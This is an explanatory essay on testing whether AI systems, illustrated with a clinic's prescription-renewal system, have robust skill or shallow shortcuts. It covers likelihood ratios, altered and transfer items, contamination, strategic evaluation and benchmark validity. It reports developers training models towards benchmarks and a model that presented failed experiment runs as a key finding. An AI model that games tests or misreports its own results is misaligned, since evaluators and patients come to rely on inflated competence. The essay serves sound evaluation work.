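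Requiring the same score in several sessions may matter less than the score itself. *MIEBL*, a paper on setting criteria for individual learners, cites a study by Schneider and colleagues in which students remembered about as much after one session at 90% as after three. It also cites a review of 136 studies, in which studies with higher criteria tended to report better results at follow-up. That pattern is weaker evidence than Richling's experiments, because researchers may set higher criteria for easier skills.

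### What a higher threshold costs

A higher threshold takes time that students could spend on something else. In the ALEKS experiment, students averaged 6.6 minutes per topic under the stricter rule and 5.1 under the looser one. At those rates, in 110 hours they would start about 1,000 topics under the stricter rule, master 789 and later answer correctly on about 500. Under the looser rule, they would start nearly 1,300 topics, master about 1,050 and later answer correctly on about 640.

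This calculation assumes that the additional topics are no harder than the rest, and it leaves out any help that learning one topic well gives with the next. Even so, the stricter rule would need a benefit much larger than two percentage points to make up for the lost time. Matayoshi and colleagues suggest using the rule less often and mainly for topics that students tend to forget.

Extra practice can have more lasting benefits in other settings. In *Effect of Paced and Unpaced Practice on Skill Application and Retention*, Péladeau, Forget and Gagné (2003) studied 168 college students in Montreal who practised statistics with computerised flashcards. Within each class, they randomly assigned students of similar ability to stop at a mastery criterion or continue beyond it. Those who continued did better, especially in long-term retention. Telling students to practise faster brought no further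 gain.

These students practised every week, while an ALEKS student usually does the extra questions within minutes of the earlier ones. Spreading practice over time helps memory, which may partly explain the difference. Péladeau and colleagues also report that, according to an earlier review, the benefit of extra practice on cognitive tasks fades after five or six weeks, but that figure is uncertain because the longest interval in the review's data for such tasks was 28 days.

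A strict criterion can also make students work harder before the test. Richling describes a 1974 experiment by Semb with 89 undergraduates, who had to retake quizzes until they scored either 100% or at least 60%. They did worse on their first attempts when 60% was enough, probably because they had less reason to prepare. Raising a clinic's pass mark does not motivate a prescription system to prepare, so this is another benefit that may not carry over from students to AI.

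A higher mastery threshold reliably keeps more of the students who would do badly later from moving on, and it gives useful practice to students who are still struggling. It adds little for students who already answer easily, and in ALEKS it hardly reduced forgetting. A teacher who needs to know whether students will remember a topic next month, or can use it in an unfamiliar problem, will learn more from one delayed question or one transfer question than from two more questions of the same kind today.

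## Telling shallow pattern-matching from robust skill

Transfer questions have the same advantage over familiar ones for testing AI systems, and likelihood ratios show how large that advantage can be.

Suppose a prescription system either can judge renewals skillfully or relies on a shortcut that works for most requests it receives. On ordinary requests, a system with the skill is right 95% of the time and one with the shortcut is right 94%. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the system has the skill by 0.95/0.94, or about 1.01. After 100 correct answers in a row, those odds have grown by a factor of only 2.9, so a doctor who started with even odds would be 74% sure that the system has the skill.

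Now suppose the doctor alters three requests so that the shortcut usually fails. A skilled system still gets such requests right 95% of the time, but the shortcut works on only 30% of them. Three correct answers multiply the odds that the system is skilled by 32, which raises the doctor's confidence in its skill from 50% to 97%.

This comparison overstates the value of ordinary requests, because a skilled system will rarely get 100 of them right in a row. It will usually get about five wrong, and each error divides the odds by 1.2. A record of 95 right and five wrong raises the odds by only 10%. On average, testing a skilled system on one altered request provides as much evidence as testing it on about 1,000 ordinary ones. If the two success rates on ordinary requests were equal, those requests would provide no evidence, no matter how many were tested.

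The 100 correct answers are still good evidence that the system is reliable on similar requests, with a lower bound of 97% on the success rate, but they are very weak evidence about different requests.

Jo and Wilson describe a skill model, DINO, that fits this situation. Unlike DINA, it assumes a test taker needs only one of several skills to pass an item. If a shortcut counts as one of those skills, an item that can be solved with either the shortcut or the robust skill provides almost no evidence about which one the system used.

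A doctor who wants to write a test item that only the real skill can solve has to guess what shortcuts the system might use. Changing the dose in an item exposes a system that has memorized its answers, but a program that approves every request will still pass if the new dose is safe. A sensible doctor would first list the likely shortcuts, then write items that each shortcut would get wrong. Correct answers then count against only the shortcuts on the list.

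### Shallow and robust skill

Suppose a task changes but still requires the same skill. A system's skill is robust under that change if its success rate stays about the same, and shallow if the rate falls sharply. The same skill can be robust under one change and shallow under another.

| Change | Example in a renewal request | What a shortcut might do |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers | The dose is 40 mg instead of 20 mg | Repeat the answer it stored for 20 mg |
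| Rewording or irrelevant text | The patient describes a side effect in everyday words and mentions a holiday | Miss the side effect because the usual term is absent |
| Reversed convention | On this form, 10 means no pain instead of the worst pain | Read a 10 as severe pain |
| New combination | The patient takes two drugs that the system has only seen separately | Check each drug but not the pair |
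| Using a concept after defining it | The system explains what a contraindication is, then has to find one in a patient's record | Give a good definition and miss the case |

A test should include some changes to the input that alter the correct answer and some that don't, as in Harding and Sharadin's test for trying. If every change left the correct answer the same, a system that ignores its input would pass.

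### New numbers in school mathematics

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and made 50 variants of each with different names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the variants than on the originals. In a separate test, they added irrelevant remarks, such as that some of the kiwis in a problem were smaller than average, and scores fell by up to 65%. They concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

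In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the main experiment with 20 of the models. Their analysis gave each of the 100 original problems its own level of difficulty, because the 50 variants of a problem are not independent of each other. Only 8 of the 20 models then showed a statistically significant change.

They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what the first study reported. A model that sets up a problem correctly but multiplies two long numbers wrongly has made an arithmetic error rather than misunderstood the problem. When they accounted for the size of the numbers, the effect was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases.

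The wording of the prompt mattered too. Długosz and colleagues rewrote the solutions to the original prompt's eight worked examples in four ways. Two of the new prompts had the model write a short program so that a computer did the arithmetic. Five of the eight models no longer showed a significant drop with any of the new prompts.

A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. If a model solves 80% of the 100 original problems, the standard error of that score is four percentage points, so a true fall of three or four points would be hard to detect. Many models' scores fell together, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the models all answered variants of the same 100 problems. If the new numbers made those problems harder, all the scores would tend to fall.

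In another 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI controlled more carefully for difficulty. They commissioned about 1,000 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to GSM8K on features such as the number of steps and how often people solved them. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models showed little sign of a drop. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised some of it.

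### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, tested whether models can use the concepts they define. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. Even when they did, they failed about 40% of the tasks that involved writing or editing an example of the concept, and more than a quarter of those that asked whether something was an example, where guessing would get half wrong.

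The paper explains that exams for people can be short because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and a few well-chosen questions can rule out all of them. Someone who can define a haiku can nearly always recognise one, so a teacher learns a lot from the definition alone. A tester learns much less from the same question when a model gives good definitions whether or not it can use the concept.

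These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures probably overstate the problem in today's best models. The argument about exams still applies, because a tester can't assume that a new system misunderstands things in the ways people do.

### Rewording in 2026

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on working out who is ahead of whom in a line. Each item has one sentence for each pair of neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and the sentences are in random order. The question is whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The same rule applies to a line of four people and a line of 1,024.

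Each item also has a second version with the same meaning, in which some sentences are reversed, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy". To count as competent, a model has to get every version right at every length. Jiang and Zhai point out that a finite test can show that a model fails this standard but can't prove that the model meets it.

With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original items right, but it got both the original and the reworded version right in only 56.8% of pairs. GPT-5-mini scored 70% on the original versions and 72% on the reworded ones, but in a third of the pairs it got one version right and the other wrong. Comparing its average scores would have hidden this inconsistency.

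Vocabulary also made a large difference. When the researchers replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original versions fell from 93% to 71%. The model answered yes to 78% of these items, though yes was correct for only half. The same change raised one Qwen model's accuracy from 81% to 86%. When the researchers invented new words for directions and explained which ones were opposites, accuracy on the reworded versions was only about 55%, close to guessing.

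Those models answered with little or no written reasoning. Jiang and Zhai also tested GPT-5.4 with four levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Original, 4 to 1,024 people | Reworded, 4 to 1,024 people | Original, 2,048 people | Reworded, 2,048 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
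| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

At high effort, rewording makes almost no difference up to 1,024 people, then lowers the score by 29 points at 2,048. Length may not be the only cause, because the researchers also changed how they presented the longest items. GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and later ones may handle longer lines. But the table still gives a clinic reason for caution. High effort used thousands of words of reasoning per question, and a supplier who switched to a lower setting to save money could lose the robustness that the clinic had tested.

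The test has a shortcut of its own, as Jiang and Zhai acknowledge. The person at the front appears in only one sentence, which puts them ahead of someone else. A model can answer by finding that sentence, without working out the order of the line. Both methods give the right answer on every item, so we can't tell from a perfect score which one the model used. Questions about two people in the middle of the line would make it easier to tell the methods apart, because each of them appears in two sentences, once ahead and once behind.

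A model that favors one answer can also appear to be reasoning. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) gave seven models sets of logical conditions and asked whether all the conditions in a set could be true at once. Because a model that answers yes too often can score deceptively well, the test required each yes to include an example that satisfied every condition, which a program then checked.

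Some early weaknesses have largely disappeared. Older models were sensitive to the order of the facts in a problem, but reordering alone changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points in Jiang and Zhai's test. Rewording hardly affected GPT-5.4 at medium or high effort over a wide range of lengths. Even in 2024, the leading models had little difficulty with new school mathematics problems. The remaining failures in these experiments mostly involve unfamiliar words, very long inputs or models that answer without reasoning first.

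### Harder items, human errors and large stores of patterns

A common objection is that altered items may simply be harder, as with the larger numbers in *GSM-Symbolic*. If so, even a skilled system will do worse on them. Suppose the doctor's three altered requests are hard enough to cut a skilled system's success rate from 95% to 80%, while the shortcut still succeeds 30% of the time. Three correct answers then multiply the odds that the system is skilled by 19 instead of 32, which is still strong evidence.

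Extra difficulty in the altered items matters more when the system fails than when it succeeds. An error on an altered request divides the odds of skill by 14 if skilled systems succeed 95% of the time, but by only 3.5 if they succeed 80% of the time. A tester therefore needs to know how hard the altered items are before concluding that a system is shallow. The doctor could find out by giving them to other doctors. Zhang and colleagues made a similar check by comparing how often people solved the old and new mathematics problems.

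People fail altered items too. In Kelly and colleagues' experiment, nearly half of the students who gave three correct answers in a row then failed the transfer question. Few teachers would say that those students can't reason, so it seems unfair to say it of a model with a similar record. This objection has less force when deciding whether to certify a system, since a teacher wouldn't certify those students in the transferred skill either. If competent doctors also miss a drug interaction when a request contains irrelevant details, the clinic needs a second check on such requests, whether a doctor or the system handles them first.

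One objection is that a large enough set of patterns may amount to skill. Harding and Sharadin accepted something like this about Kevin, who would be able to detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase in existence. Doctronic's system covers about 190 drugs, which can form about 18,000 pairs. A system could store the right answer for every pair. If interactions only ever involved two drugs, that table would be complete, and a doctor would have no reason to care whether the system understood pharmacology.

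There are more than a million ways to choose three drugs from 190, and almost two billion ways to choose five, before counting differences in dose, age or kidney function. A system can't store all of these cases, so it has to work out new ones from what it has learned about their parts. Testing it on new combinations shows whether it can. If it succeeds on a wide range of combinations that it can't have stored, there may be no useful difference between having enough patterns and having the skill.

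### Contamination and training towards the test

A test is contaminated when its items, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. This gives the model a shortcut that works on exactly those items, so repeating them is useless as a check. New items remove this shortcut, and a program can generate as many as the tester wants. But a model can still become familiar with the way the program generates items.

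A developer can also train a model towards a test without using any of its items. A developer who knows that a benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions in English can train the model on thousands of similar ones. The model will then improve on new questions of that kind, and a contamination check will find nothing wrong, but the model's score will overstate how well it handles a patient who writes in Spanish. Jiang and Zhai found a similar limit when they trained models on their ordering task. Training on correct answers brought little improvement on kinds of item they had held out. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting answers right, carried over better but left substantial failures.

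In *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, Truong, Wang and colleagues use game theory to study how an evaluator can discourage this. In their model, the evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, while the developer may know others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer does best by concentrating on that list. They prove that a fixed list cannot guarantee the best result for society if it leaves out some relevant tasks.

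The proposed remedy is to keep the tasks secret and draw one at random. The developer then does best by preparing for every task it thinks might come up. If it believes the evaluator's pool is broad, it will prepare broadly, even for tasks the evaluator has never thought of. A clinic could use the same idea by telling a supplier that it will test the system on unusual requests, without saying which kinds.

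The secret wears out because each published result reveals something about the pool. In the paper's model, the upper limit on society's loss grows in proportion to this fraction:

tasks revealed so far / (tasks revealed so far + all relevant tasks)

With 400 relevant tasks and eight revealed each month, the fraction reaches 19% after one year and 55% after five. Revealing only two a month keeps it to 23% after five years but makes each month's score about twice as noisy.

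Truong and colleagues show that an evaluator can counter these leaks by continually shifting the pool towards neglected tasks, for example after users report failures that the test didn't predict. They tried this in a simulation based on 48 AI systems' answers to MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark. The evaluator began with tasks covering four of eight skills. When the pool never changed, the developer's training drifted further and further from what society needed, but when the evaluator regularly corrected the pool, the drift peaked and then shrank. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely updating the pool, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks work.

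Keeping a test secret won't make a developer prepare broadly if the developer has correctly guessed that the evaluator cares about only a few things. Adding tasks is also slow. HELM, a large public evaluation project, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, according to the paper. And a private test is harder for outsiders to check, so they have to trust whoever runs it to have written a fair answer key.

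### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the quality it is supposed to measure. A reading test that mostly rewards fast typing lacks it, even if the scores are precise and nobody has cheated. Construct validity can be low because a shortcut can solve the test's items, or because the tester never clearly defined the quality.

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues report a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by 29 experts. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure abilities that have no agreed definition, such as reasoning, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Jo and Wilson describe a related problem with MMLU-Pro. It is meant to measure understanding and reasoning, but a single question may also require factual recall and language skill, so a higher score doesn't show which of these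 has improved.

One way to check a benchmark is to compare its scores with success at real work. The research group Epoch AI did this with its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the first round, from October. The round's 11 tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each task had a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet.

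Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. They were also close on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Lee reports scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

In November, Hong tested the next versions of both models and four other models on Epoch's work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). All six, including the two at the top of the index, fell short of the standard for employees. A manager who saw only the index would have known which models were strongest overall, but not that their work would fall short of that standard.

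These results don't prove that the models' benchmark scores came from shallow pattern-matching. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often compare AI systems with earlier ones instead of with people, so a model can top an index without meeting a human standard. An index also averages scores across skills, and models differ in which skills they're best at. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three on software engineering. Epoch's work may also need skills few benchmarks test, such as judging which result matters most.

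A high overall rank on work tasks can hide a weakness too. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks from areas such as chip design, law and biology, but found it weak at software engineering. The best model overall may not be the best for a particular job, so a clinic would have to test the models it is considering on prescriptions.

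Some errors in Epoch's first round seem to come from knowing a procedure without understanding its purpose. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It had carried out the steps of an experiment but missed an error that an experienced researcher would probably have noticed. Astra might well have answered correctly if a test item had asked it to explain the risk of a tight output limit.

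Hong and colleagues did decide to trust a model with basic chart-making. They removed it from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. They had judged the model on the real task by the real standard, so they didn't need to assume that success on a benchmark would carry over.

### Designing a test that shortcuts fail

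If a clinic has time to check 200 answers and checks only ordinary requests, it will learn the success rate on those quite precisely but almost nothing about other kinds of request. It could instead check 20 answers for each of ten kinds of request, including reworded ones, unusual forms and new drug combinations.

The number of kinds then matters more than the number of answers. If the kinds were a random sample of those the system will encounter, the zero-failure bound would apply to them as it does to single answers. A system that handled all ten well could still fail on up to 26% of kinds, and one that handled 20 well could fail on up to 14%. In practice, testers choose kinds they can think of, so even these limits may be too optimistic.

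The pass mark should apply to the kind of request the system handles worst, not to the average. A system that is right 95% of the time on nine kinds of request and 50% of the time on the tenth averages 90.5%. It would have about an even chance of passing a test that requires 90% overall. If it passed, patients who send the tenth kind of request would get the wrong decision half the time.

The pass mark for each kind of question has to allow for chance, because the lowest of ten scores will often be low by bad luck. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time on each of the ten kinds. If the clinic requires 18 out of 20 on every kind, the system has a 54% chance of failing at least one. If it requires 16 out of 20, that chance falls to under 3%, and a system that is right only half the time on one kind still has less than a 1% chance of passing. The lower mark will often miss smaller weaknesses,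 since a system that is right 80% of the time on one kind would pass that part of the test more often than not.

Matched pairs are useful when the doctor suspects that wording matters. The clinic sends two wordings of the same request and gives credit only if the system decides both correctly. This would have revealed GPT-5-mini's instability on the ordering task, which its average scores didn't show. Pairs in which the correct decision differs are just as important. The clinic can take a request that should be approved, add one drug that makes renewal dangerous, and check whether the system still approves it.

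Altered items are most useful the first time. Once a developer has seen that the clinic tests reversed pain scales, it can train the system on them, and a correct answer will no longer show that the system reads the instructions on an unfamiliar form. New items of the same kind help against memorised answers but not against this training. The clinic should therefore save some kinds of alteration for the final test and replace them afterwards. Requests that have caused errors at other clinics are a good source of new kinds of alteration, because they reflect weaknesses that earlier testers did not think to look for.
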